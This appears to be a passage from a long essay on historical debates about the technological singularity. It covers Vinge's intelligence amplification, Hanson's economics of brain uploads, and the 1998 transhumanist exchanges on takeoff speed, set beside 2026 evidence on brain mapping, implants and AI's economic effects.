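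Another proposal for amplifying human intelligence was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in 1998, and for some years afterwards a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had machines. The advantage faded as programs improved, and a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best of them.

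Vinge also considered connecting computers directly to the nervous system. He thought a link carrying just 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims. Because the brain can learn, surgeons might not need to target precise neurons for such a link. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place "an enormous web of electrodes" with great precision. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder still. For that, he suggested having the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming, and trying it first in animals.

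These difficulties weaken his claim that amplification is easier. Amplification with tools outside the skull needs no theory of the brain, but a fast link inside the skull requires much of the knowledge that the approach was supposed to avoid. The claim is also weaker because AI researchers made progress without first working out what people are. They trained neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing and let the networks find the patterns.

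Vinge had hoped this route would also be safer, since people would take part in what came next, but he ended up less confident. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from predators. But a machine without human aggression wouldn't necessarily care about humans, as Bostrom's park bench example illustrates.

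### Porting a brain

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if computers became as powerful as brains long before anyone could program them to think. He had worked in AI research for nine years and had come to think that designing a mind might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt.

Hanson's alternative requires two advances in neuroscience. Researchers first learn to recognise small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, and find a good enough rule for how each unit changes when signals reach it. They then take one brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer that runs all the rules together should respond to the world much as the original brain did. Hanson compared this to "porting" software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing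 how it achieves its results, as long as she understands the language it is written in.

So an upload needs a good theory of neurons but not a theory of intelligence. Hanson was confident that suitable rules exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry act locally and because brains keep working despite small disturbances. He admitted that the rules might be hard to find, and he expected failures along the way. He thought a model with an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

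A working upload could earn money even with crude eyes and fingers, for example by writing novels or doing mathematics. Investors would then pay to create more uploads, and Hanson called the day they began doing so "the dawn".

### What copying does to wages

He worked through the consequences using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone make a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions and would have to pay for its own brain and body. She agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living.

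Let w be a lawyer's annual wage, m the lowest income an uploaded copy of her would accept, K the price of the copy's hardware and r the interest rate. If the copy borrows the whole price and pays only interest, copying is worthwhile whenever w is greater than m + rK. Suppose lawyers earn $100,000, the copy would live on $20,000, and the hardware costs $200,000 at 10 per cent interest. The copy needs $40,000 and can earn $100,000, so the lawyer makes it, and the same reasoning applies to the next copy. Copying stops when competition has pushed the wage down to $40,000. If the price of hardware then falls to $20,000, the wage can fall to $22,000.

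Most lawyers may refuse to live this way, but refusing doesn't protect them. Hanson's argument requires only a few who accept, as long as they are too many to agree among themselves to keep wages up. The number of contract lawyers then rises, many of the original ones lose their work, and a large share of those still practising are copies of the same woman.

Some things would slow this down. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by working beside others, so thinking fast would help uploads less while their coworkers were still human. Many copies of one upload might also lack the variety that creative trades need. But a profession with no uploads would not be safe for long, because investors could pay to train one upload and then copy it, just as software companies recover the cost of writing a program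 by selling many copies.

Population would rise for the same reason. Human children take about two decades to become productive, while a copied upload is a trained adult from the start. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could build brains and lenders would finance them. Total wealth would also grow, but more slowly. If wealth doubles while the population increases tenfold, the average person has a fifth of what they had before.

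Uploads could also run faster than people. Hanson calculated that, with Drexler's molecular computers, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running 260 times faster than ours, with limbs that could keep up. It would use 16 watts and glow in air. He thought that if fast uploads could also increase wealth proportionally faster, interest rates would rise by the same factor. An economy that doubles every fifteen years would then double every three weeks. That would require mines, factories and power stations to speed up 260 times as well, which is much harder than speeding up an upload.

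In Hanson's account, history changes suddenly because investors can copy and speed up ordinary human minds, without anyone becoming more intelligent. His argument therefore avoids the least certain step in Good's and Yudkowsky's, that each mind will design a more intelligent one.

### Who would gain

Hanson expected natural selection to shape human values again, because uploads could be copied so quickly. Investors would lend to capable people who were glad to be alive even when life was hard, and those people's copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. Over many rounds, selection would favour whatever habits brought a family of copies the best long-term return. Raising children would be a poor investment and "frills" would disappear, but some leisure would survive because rested workers produce more. Uploads would come to see deleting a recent copy as something like forgetting a party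 after drinking too much.

He still thought the change could make almost everyone better off. Wages would fall, but land, companies and other capital would rise in value, so a person who owned a broad mix of assets could stop working and grow richer. He advised governments to tax uploads instead of banning them and to give the money to those who lost out. He also opposed delaying uploading, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and copies of the first few dozen uploads could then fill nearly every job before anyone else could compete.

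The weak point is that most people have little to sell except their work, and someone with no assets gains nothing when assets become more valuable. Hanson recognised this and recommended selling shares of one's future wages to buy into mutual funds, but the market for such shares barely exists even now. His tax would work in principle, but he also noted that governments often fail to compensate people who lose from a change that benefits society as a whole. The tax would also be strange, because it would take money from billions of poor uploads and give it to relatively rich humans.

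### Possible, but only weakly superhuman

Vinge had put uploading aside in his 1993 list of routes. In September 1998, in the debate that Finney and colleagues preserve, he credited it with one advantage, that it "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments". He didn't say which arguments he meant, but Hanson's comparison with porting makes the point fairly clear. Many people doubt that any programmer could ever write down how a mind works, and uploading doesn't require anyone to do so.

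The physicist Roger Penrose's objection still applies, because he held that the brain relies on physical processes no computer can reproduce. If he is right, no computer copy of a brain would work, however carefully it was made. Hanson thought Penrose was extremely unlikely to be right. Others would doubt that an upload feels anything. Hanson replied that it must at least act as if it does, which is all his economics requires.

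Vinge's reservation, that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, fits Hanson's scenario exactly. Hanson assumed that people would still understand too little about the brain to redesign it. He thought the upload era would end when they learned enough to do so, or when somebody achieved AI at a competitive price. Vinge was more interested in what would happen after roughly that point, which Hanson did not forecast.

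### How many rounds in fifty years

Yudkowsky thought human enhancement was better suited to fiction than to forecasting. Replying to Finney on 12 September 1998, he observed that in most of Vinge's early stories, including the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, superhuman minds came from enhancing people. He said enhancement suited a novelist because it was slow. He placed it in a loop he called "Horizon", which has two stages, while a self-improving AI needs only one. Yudkowsky had written guides to raising intelligence by brain surgery, and he said the methods needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be really effective. He thought enhanced people might write the last lines of the AI's code, but "we will not actually be the Singularity".

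Four days later Vinge conceded that amplification might develop slowly. He added that it might be explosive once it happened, and that it could arrive unnoticed from seemingly unrelated research.

In September 1999, Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, estimated the delay. Researchers had just made mice more intelligent by altering a gene, and Robert Bradbury, who also posted there, found this hopeful. Leitl answered that even if the technique worked in humans, and society approved it and used it widely, the effect would take 25 to 30 years to become measurable. Each further step would take another two decades, because the improved children would have to grow up before they could contribute to the next step.

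The table shows n, the number of full cycles that fit into fifty years. If each cycle multiplies some useful ability by 1 + g, the last column gives the g needed to double that ability in n cycles, found by solving (1 + g)ⁿ = 2.

| Route | Length of a cycle | Cycles in 50 years | Gain per cycle needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, or surgery begun in infancy | 20 years | 2 | 41% |
| Implants for adults | 8 years | 6 | 12% |
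| Faster computers for uploads | 2 years | 25 | 2.8% |
| A program revised once a week | 1 week | about 2,600 | 0.03% |

The twenty years come from Leitl, and the two years are the doubling time in Yudkowsky's series. The eight years run from the founding of Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, in 2016 to its first human operation in 2024. Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first patient, gives both dates. The weekly revision is only an example.

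The genetic route looks hopeless by comparison, but the table slightly understates its potential. Geneticists can try better methods without waiting for the first enhanced children to grow up, so fifty years could produce many successively improved year groups. The two cycles count only how often enhanced people can do the research themselves, which is the loop an explosion depends on. The row for faster computers also understates the gain, because each cycle doubles the upload's speed instead of adding 2.8 per cent. Twenty-five doublings make it about 33 million times faster, though still with a human mind. Nearly all of the program's 2,600 revisions would achieve nothing if the improvements ran out after ten, as they more or less did for Eurisko.

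Leitl thought uploading was the real threshold for enhancing humans and that anything less was "comparatively insignificant". An uploaded person running at Hanson's figure of 260 times normal speed would do twenty years of thinking in four weeks. Leitl was unimpressed by implants because putting a million wires into a jelly-like brain would be hard even with nanotechnology, and a society able to do it could also build computers the size of buildings, which somebody would surely use for AI. Adults would also need drugs to make their brains as adaptable as a toddler's. Bradbury replied that fast links and tiny medical robots could still achieve a good deal, and that people would work on them first because brains already exist and uploads do not.

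Since Leitl foresaw a race between uploads and AIs, he wanted to help the uploads. The simplest uploading method he knew was to freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. He believed scientists more or less knew how to do the slicing and scanning, so he recommended spending money on the freezing.

### Brain maps and brain emulation in 2026

The bottleneck turned out to be elsewhere. Laboratories now preserve small brains chemically, cut them into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the results. The table combines its figures with those for the fruit-fly map published in September 2026, which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) called the largest brain map to date.

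| Animal | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | The whole nervous system of 302 neurons, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | The whole brain and nerve cord, about 166,000 neurons |
| Young zebrafish | The whole brain imaged, with corrections still under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 16,000 cells, with 104 neurons fully checked |

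That human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. The first worm map appeared in 1986, and the number of neurons in the largest complete map has since grown about 550-fold, doubling roughly every 4.4 years. Reaching the human brain's 86 billion or so neurons would take another nineteen doublings. At the same rate, a complete human map would arrive around 2110, and at twice that rate, in the late 2060s. Two data points are too few to establish a reliable trend, but the estimate shows how large the gap is.

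Mapping has also become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish work costs roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than fish neurons. The images would fill more than two billion terabytes. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

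Hardware is less of an obstacle. Hanson assumed that running a brain takes 10¹⁵ instructions a second. Multiplying the report's figures for a mouse neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives 26 to 340 times as much. That is within reach of the largest supercomputers, although memory and the links between processors remain a problem.

The strongest evidence against an early upload is that nobody has faithfully emulated all 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans. Scientists have had its wiring diagram for forty years, but their models reproduce only some of its behaviour. Electron microscopy shows which cells connect but little about the molecules that determine how each cell responds. No laboratory has yet recorded every signal from even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

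A stunt with the new fly brain map illustrates the gap. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that within days of the map's publication, a developer had connected a simulation of the network to *Doom*, the game Clemmensen had once admired for its interface. The simulated neurons controlled the player only because the developer had decided which cells would mean "turn" and "shoot".

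### Implants, and the likely order

A small number of patients now have brain implants. Neuralink had 21 trial participants at the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's own announcements. The trials run in four countries, and no regulator has approved the device for general sale. The participants are paralysed and control a computer by trying to move. Several have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute.

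This is an excellent result for someone who can't move their hands, but it restores an ordinary ability and doesn't add to intelligence. The rate is also about a tenth of the 100 bits a second that Vinge considered low, and a hundred-thousandth of what he hoped to send through the optic nerve. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported that Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery during 2026. In July a participant steered a wheelchair by thought. A Chinese industry analysis from August, 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), still described the technology as in clinical validation.

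Yudkowsky and Leitl were therefore right that enhancement would be slow, and AI is well ahead of both enhancement and uploading. Leitl was wrong in the same message to say that AI written by humans would never matter, unless he meant only programs written by hand. Hanson's forecast was conditional on AI being harder than copying a brain, which now looks doubtful. AI is even helping progress toward uploading, since AI software traces most of the neurons in the new brain maps and is a main reason the cost of mapping has fallen.

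His wage argument, however, applies to any software that can do a person's job, whether or not it copies a brain. A program that requires no income has an m of zero, so the wage for that job could fall to the cost of the computer and the electricity, which is lower than even the most willing upload could accept.

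## The case for a surge rather than a sudden break

Max More never doubted that human-level AI would arrive, and he hoped to become superintelligent himself. But in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought progress would speed up a great deal, but that existing companies, factories and institutions would keep the change continuous. Several other transhumanists reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Their objections to Vinge's singularity are harder to dismiss than those of people who thought machines could never think, because the transhumanists accepted most of his premises.

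### From human level to superhuman

Most people who heard Vinge's idea doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but they usually accepted that if someone did, superintelligence would soon follow. By contrast, More was confident about human-level AI but sceptical about the step to superintelligence, mainly because humans already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists have not used it to make people smarter.

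Max More accepted that engineers could speed up a human-level machine, but he argued that a faster mind would still have a limited imagination and a limited capacity for long chains of reasoning. A community of human researchers could also match its speed by dividing up the work. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, and that millions working together would bring swift improvements but no radical break. Raising intelligence itself, he argued, might take years, decades or even centuries.

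Dividing up work is not a full substitute for speed. A thousand mathematicians can check a thousand cases at once, but they can't finish a proof in a thousandth of the time if each step depends on the one before. The comparison with cognitive scientists also understates the machines' advantage. A programmer can copy a program, change one part, test the result overnight and restore the original if it fails, which a neuroscientist cannot do with her own brain.

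More's better point is that an AI's access to its own code is of little use without better ideas about intelligence. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules but still ran short of discoveries. Since 2012, however, AI developers have made much progress with one broad method, training larger networks on more data, so progress has depended less on new theories of intelligence than More supposed. It has also taken years, which fits his forecast of a surge rather than a sudden break.

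Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this "the best objection raised" in the discussion. He replied that a machine with every human ability would already be well past human level, because it would also have the abilities of a computer. In *Singularity Analysis*, the longer text behind that message, Yudkowsky (1998) imagined joining Deep Blue to Kasparov. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, blank out for a fraction of a second while it searched a million moves, and return with the answer. A programmer with a brain region devoted to code, just as humans have one for vision, would have a similar advantage.

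Yudkowsky then described how such a machine would develop in terms of its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware available to the program, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. As the program becomes more intelligent, it can improve its own efficiency, but if each improvement leads to a much smaller one, it stalls at a "bottleneck". Yudkowsky expected this to happen below human level, while the program could refine its code but did not yet understand its own architecture. Once it understood its architecture, its intelligence would "snap" upward and quickly pass ours.

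Yudkowsky conceded that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that every mind gets stuck there. He answered that genes and early development wire people's brains, not people themselves, so the human level shows where that process stalled, not where a self-improving mind would. Even so, he wrote more than once that Max More could be right.

How quickly AI moved beyond human level would depend on how much hardware the first program needed. If a crude AI required a hundred times the power of a brain to reach human level, then once it became as efficient as a brain it would have 99 per cent of its hardware to spare, and the jump in intelligence would be large. If clever programmers reached human level with a tenth of a brain's power, the machine might have no spare hardware and could stay at human level through two or three more doublings of computer power.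 Yudkowsky thought this pause would last ten years at most. Ten years of human-level AI without superintelligence would be much closer to what More expected than to what Vinge expected.

Hanson asked what these conclusions were based on, if not comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that he had designed the machine and this was how he thought it would work. Because nobody had built the machine, its design could not count as evidence against More's position.

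### Money, machinery and slower partners

More found it even harder to believe that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. He thought the idea came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. A superintelligence would need money, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would depend on people, companies and other machines that worked at their own pace. It would speed up the economy around it only slightly, and a lone superintelligence would achieve much less than billions of people with improved tools and minds.

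The development of Moderna's covid-19 vaccine shows how little of a project's time can go on design. The company chose the vaccine's design in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, which was extraordinarily fast and took a great deal of public money. Nearly all of those months went on manufacturing, trials in people and review of the results. A designer who thought a million times faster would have saved about two days. To save more, the designer would have needed predictions that regulators trusted enough to let the company skip some of the trials.

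More's argument works best for things that someone has to build, test or get permission for. He conceded that advances made by pure reasoning would face fewer constraints, and software can spread worldwide without a factory. He also allowed that superintelligence might appear suddenly and denied only that its effects would be sudden. He could therefore be right about the economy even if a program crossed the takeoff threshold overnight.

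He thought physical change would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". Bostrom took up that possibility in a message to the list the day after Yudkowsky's. If general assemblers came first, Bostrom argued, fast uploads would follow, and their weak superhumanity would be enough for a singularity. This scenario avoids More's doubt about how a human-level mind becomes a better one, and it includes the rapid manufacturing that More had treated as the exception.

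Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology for the same purpose. In the exchange that Finney and colleagues preserve, he said he was not an authority on it but that Drexler had assured him fast manufacturing was possible. If Drexler worried about programming such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him that this seemed more likely than the manufacturing. He admitted that each expert was confident about his own part. A takeoff within an hour or a year therefore required both of them to be right. Since nobody has built an assembler, More's exception does not yet apply, and his case for slow physical change is stronger now than it was in 1998.

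More restated it four years later in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a conversation with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts technology by extending curves of computing power. More argued that these curves might describe when inventions appear but not when people put them to use. Electricity, the telephone and the steel mill had all taken decades to have wide effects. While advising businesses on change, he had repeatedly seen customer-relations projects fail even though the software worked, because managers kept their old procedures and employee incentives, habits he called "future shock absorbers".

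Kurzweil answered that adoption was also speeding up, as measured by how long each invention took to reach a quarter of the American population. Max More accepted most of this. He thought delays might postpone the transition by only a couple of years, or perhaps by twenty, and that events would follow Kurzweil's curves more closely as the date approached. Kurzweil calculated that their best guesses, around 2045 and around mid-century, were only about five years apart. He was also happy to call his own conservative forecast a "surge", a term that covers almost any growth short of an instantaneous jump, even though he predicted machine intelligence trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by mid-century.

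### How fast AI has reached output

More's example in 1998 was the office computer, which businesses had used for decades before economists saw much improvement in productivity. US figures show this delay. Output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, while companies were buying computers in large numbers, and nearly twice as fast in the decade after that. In More's view, the gains could not come until companies reorganised their work around the machines.

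The same thing seems to happen with AI in factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to compare manufacturers that did and did not use AI in 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI lowered productivity and profits at first. Manufacturers accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and cut staff while they adjusted, and older businesses suffered most. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived then grew faster than the rest. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because its line dips before it climbs.

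Chatbots spread much faster but also changed little at first. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from eleven occupations that seemed well suited to chatbots, including teaching, accounting and programming. By the end of 2024 most employers in the survey encouraged staff to use chatbots, yet the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time.

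The Danish records measure pay and hours rather than output, so they don't show the gain when a teacher uses the saved time to prepare better lessons. The study also covers only two years of chatbots that mostly answered questions, whereas the AI systems of late 2026 can carry out much longer tasks unaided. Still, both studies are evidence against the idea that a new kind of machine intelligence transforms an economy within weeks of becoming available.

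They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the delays they measure arise partly from managers and employees having to learn a tool and rearrange their work around it. A machine that could do a whole job, or redesign the factory itself, would remove some of those delays, but it would still have to wait for equipment, permits and customers. The evidence does not show whether that would take months or decades.

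### Social shear

On 7 September 1998, Hal Finney suggested that economic growth might be a poor measure of progress if laboratories stopped waiting for everyone else, because they would produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them (Finney, 1998). Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called the result "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide past one another, and said that such strain often ends in catastrophe.

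Hanson replied the same evening that people have always had many more ideas than they could implement, and that the rate at which they can absorb change has long limited growth. He was right that a surplus is normal and mostly harmless, but its size also matters. Suppose laboratories double their output of usable ideas every two years, while the economy doubles the number it can absorb every ten years. If they start level, then after ten years the laboratories produce sixteen times as many ideas as the economy can absorb.

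An idea becomes dangerous once some people adopt it and others who are exposed to them do not. In March 2017, for example, Microsoft issued a fix for a flaw in Windows. Many hospitals in England had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry program used the flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts. The gap between software writers and the people who maintain hospital computers had existed for years but caused few emergencies until somebody exploited it.

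Shear could therefore make More's surge go wrong, because parts of the economy may break even while the whole changes smoothly. Damien Sullivan made a related point about measurement in the messages that Finney and colleagues collected. People might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", he wrote, while an economist observed only a modest rise in national income. Slow growth in output is therefore poor evidence that nothing drastic is happening.

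### Gaps, trade and dominance

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who worked on computer models of the brain, asked how far these groups could diverge. In his comment for Hanson, he argued that people who benefit early from one technology are better placed to get the next. If progress is cumulative and knowledge spreads slowly, differences between groups will grow, perhaps until one small group dominates everyone else.

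Several forces work against this. Researchers publish their results, and latecomers can avoid the expensive mistakes of those who went first. Information is unusually easy to share because the seller still has it after the sale. An advanced group also gains from trading with a less advanced one, by the law of comparative advantage, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Technologies spread along an S-shaped curve that seemed to be getting steeper. Sandberg's example was the mobile phone, which Swedes nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s and which a sizeable share of the population owned by 1998. ChatGPT later fitted the trend, reaching an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release.

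A simple model shows how growth and diffusion together affect the gap between a leader and a follower, although Sandberg used no equations. Suppose the follower closes a fraction d of the gap each year through copying and trade, while the leader's own growth rate exceeds the follower's by e. The follower's level settles at d/(d + e) of the leader's. If d is 0.1 and e is 0.02, or two percentage points, the follower ends up at 83 per cent of the leader's level. This falls to 17 per cent if e is 0.5, and to about 1 per cent if e is 10.

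So the gap stays finite as long as some knowledge keeps leaking out. But a takeoff confined to one laboratory would raise e enormously, and d would have to rise with it to keep the others from falling far behind. Sandberg thought a small group could not get that far ahead in everything, because advanced projects need specialists from many fields and a group that included them all would no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. An AI that could copy itself into any number of specialists would avoid this limit, and Sandberg said he had made few assumptions about enhanced intelligence.

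He also examined the idea of a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He thought it would have to meet demanding conditions:

- no other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration;
- the owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing the same technology or a rival to it;
- the owner can detect such attempts;
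- the owner is clearly willing to use it to gain dominance, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it could not prevent the Soviet Union from building one. It was also poor at detecting the work. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union detonated its first bomb, a CIA estimate still put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. The nuclear powers later discouraged other countries from acquiring the weapons, but none of these powers came to dominate the world.

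Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to fail the test as well, because there would be earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes. That describes AI in 2026 well, with several American and Chinese companies building systems of comparable ability. The comparison with the bomb is weaker for the conditions themselves, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might help its owner find rivals, sabotage them and defend against attack. It could therefore create several of the missing conditions after it arrived.

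### Benford's resistive term

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity, because "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to break away. Its members would still need supplies, and protection from an envious and outraged majority, so they could command physical power only by dealing with the rest of us.

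Benford was borrowing from physics, where adding friction to an equation often turns an infinite answer into a finite one, depending on the kind of friction. Suppose some measure of progress, x, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x² per year. Without friction, x becomes infinite after one year.

| Resistance subtracted from the growth rate | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite after 1 year |
| 0.5x | Infinite after about 1.4 years |
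| 2x | Shrinks towards zero |
| 0.001x³ | Levels off at 1,000 |

Resistance proportional to x either delays the explosion by a few months or prevents it from starting, depending on whether x begins above a critical size. That critical size is another takeoff threshold. Resistance that increases faster than the growth itself always keeps x finite, but in the last row it stops the growth only after a thousandfold increase. Most people living through such an increase would hardly notice that it had stopped short of infinity. Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing in Vinge's own singularity had to become infinite.

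They did disagree about supplies. Vinge thought the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. The physicist Michael Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*, added that a superintelligence might find ways round the obstacles, and that an interruption might be temporary. He asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once the interruption ended. But he credited Benford with separating two timescales that people on the list tended to merge. An individual might pass through the singularity quickly while a society took far longer, and anyone who predicts a fast transition has to argue that both would be short.

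Yudkowsky parodied the debate in biblical verse, in a piece that appears among the posts by Finney and colleagues. In it, science-fiction authors who have watched the government bungle the space programme declare that lack of infrastructure will defeat the superintelligent. He suggested that each commentator had seen his own profession's troubles in the singularity, and he included himself, as a man who exalted the singularity above everything else because he loved intelligence. He may have been right about all of them, but that does not show which of them was wrong.

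### The curve about to peak

Alexander Chislenko, a Russian-born computer scientist, thought the whole circle shared a different bias. He had watched forecasters get excited about population, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for the explosion of that one quantity. He suggested that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is changing most dramatically. He had once extrapolated a similar trend with his son, calculating how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

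The most precise of these forecasts was a population formula that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in *Science* in 1960. It put the world's population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years remaining until late 2026. The formula fitted the historical estimates well and predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the world is approaching that date with a little over eight billion people. Energy use per American stopped rising in the 1970s, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

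The pattern Chislenko noticed has a good mathematical reason. A quantity that follows a symmetrical S-curve adds the most per year when it reaches half its final level. If attention follows the size of the yearly increase, excitement is greatest when only one doubling remains. Sandberg pointed out that growth can also change direction instead of stopping. He imagined that manufacturers unable to make chip components any smaller would turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel, which is roughly what they did when clock speeds stalled.

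Vinge accepted Chislenko's observation but thought computing was a special case. He argued that a plausible connection between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence gave people an objective reason to watch hardware, and that they had never had such a reason to watch the height of the Moon rockets or the number of barrels of oil. Chislenko doubted that the connection was so direct. He wrote that if programmers could model a small insect in 1998 and had a million times more memory and speed forty years later, they would get "a lot of very fast insects" unless somebody found better design methods.

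On this point the evidence now favours Vinge. Developers found methods that turn extra computing power into greater ability, so larger networks can do things that smaller ones can't, however long the smaller ones run. Forecasters are also still interested in computing, 28 years after Chislenko predicted that they might soon lose interest. But this evidence doesn't show how much growth is left, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

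## Whether smarter minds speed up progress without limit

Max More thought that factories and institutions would hold a superintelligence back. Hanson challenged an earlier step in the argument. He asked why anyone should believe that a more intelligent designer would reach the next improvement sooner, as Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had all assumed.

### Thirteen comments on one idea

Hanson's 1998 symposium drew 13 replies from 34 invitations. He wanted the discussion, including his own posts, to stay on Vinge's concept. In a post of 11 September, preserved by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that he had not answered Bostrom's argument about uploads because Vinge disavowed it, and that he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky too. The plan broke down when Vinge declined to make speed part of his definition. Vinge's reply to Hanson was mostly about whether people could understand superhuman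 minds. Two days after giving up on Vinge, Hanson returned to Yudkowsky, whose series of ever faster doublings was the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

### The easy improvements go first

In his own comment for the symposium, Hanson imagined an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter. Suppose the first improvement takes a month, and each later one needs the same amount of thought. The engineer thinks 1 per cent faster after each improvement, so the second takes 1/1.01 of a month and the third takes 1/1.01² of a month. The infinite series adds up to 101 months, so the engineer would become infinitely intelligent in less than eight and a half years.

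That result depends on each improvement being as hard as the last. If each one needs 1 per cent more thought than the last, every improvement takes exactly a month and growth is only exponential. If each needs 2 per cent more, each improvement takes longer than the last and growth is slower than exponential.

Hanson expected further improvements to get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling eventually adds less and less to what a student can produce. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century as the world found better ways to think and teach, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up. He wrote, "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

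The students and factory workers are weak evidence because they can't redesign the brains they learn with, and Yudkowsky could agree that such learning levels off. The IQ scores are a little better, since a cleverer population ought to be better at teaching the next generation, but psychologists still argue about how much of the rise was a gain in intelligence. The engineers are the strongest evidence because they used computers to design better computers, the loop Yudkowsky described, and the pace stayed the same.

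Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a year, and faster computers cut costs enough to raise its output by 20 per cent. The economy reaches every later level about six years early, but it still grows by 3 per cent a year. A permanent rise in the growth rate would need a steady supply of such gains, each larger than the last in absolute terms. Hanson conceded that bigger economies may grow faster, in which case an increase in intelligence would help as any increase in size does. But that process had been running for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect more from it than the acceleration already seen in history.

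John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. He added that an AI could pass every improvement directly to its successors, as human culture does and genes do not. Hanson agreed that this would make progress faster, all else being equal, but asked how much faster and whether all else was equal.

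Finney offered a more economic version of the argument, in which total computing power might overtake total human brainpower within a few decades and the world's ability to solve problems might then grow as fast as computing did. Hanson replied that even if all this were true, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would make the world 32 times richer in a decade, but he was not sure it was fast enough to match what Vinge had in mind.

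### What an explosion would require

Three months before the symposium, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) worked out what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. He treated growth as a market in which technology offers projects and savers pay for them. So far, he argued, savers' impatience has largely set the rate of return. A useful invention draws in more savings but hardly changes the return, because competing investors start each new project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile. Better technology can push returns and growth very high only when investment approaches the limit of the world's wealth.

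With the values Hanson thought most typical, his equations reduce to

A = (ρ − n)/(i − s)

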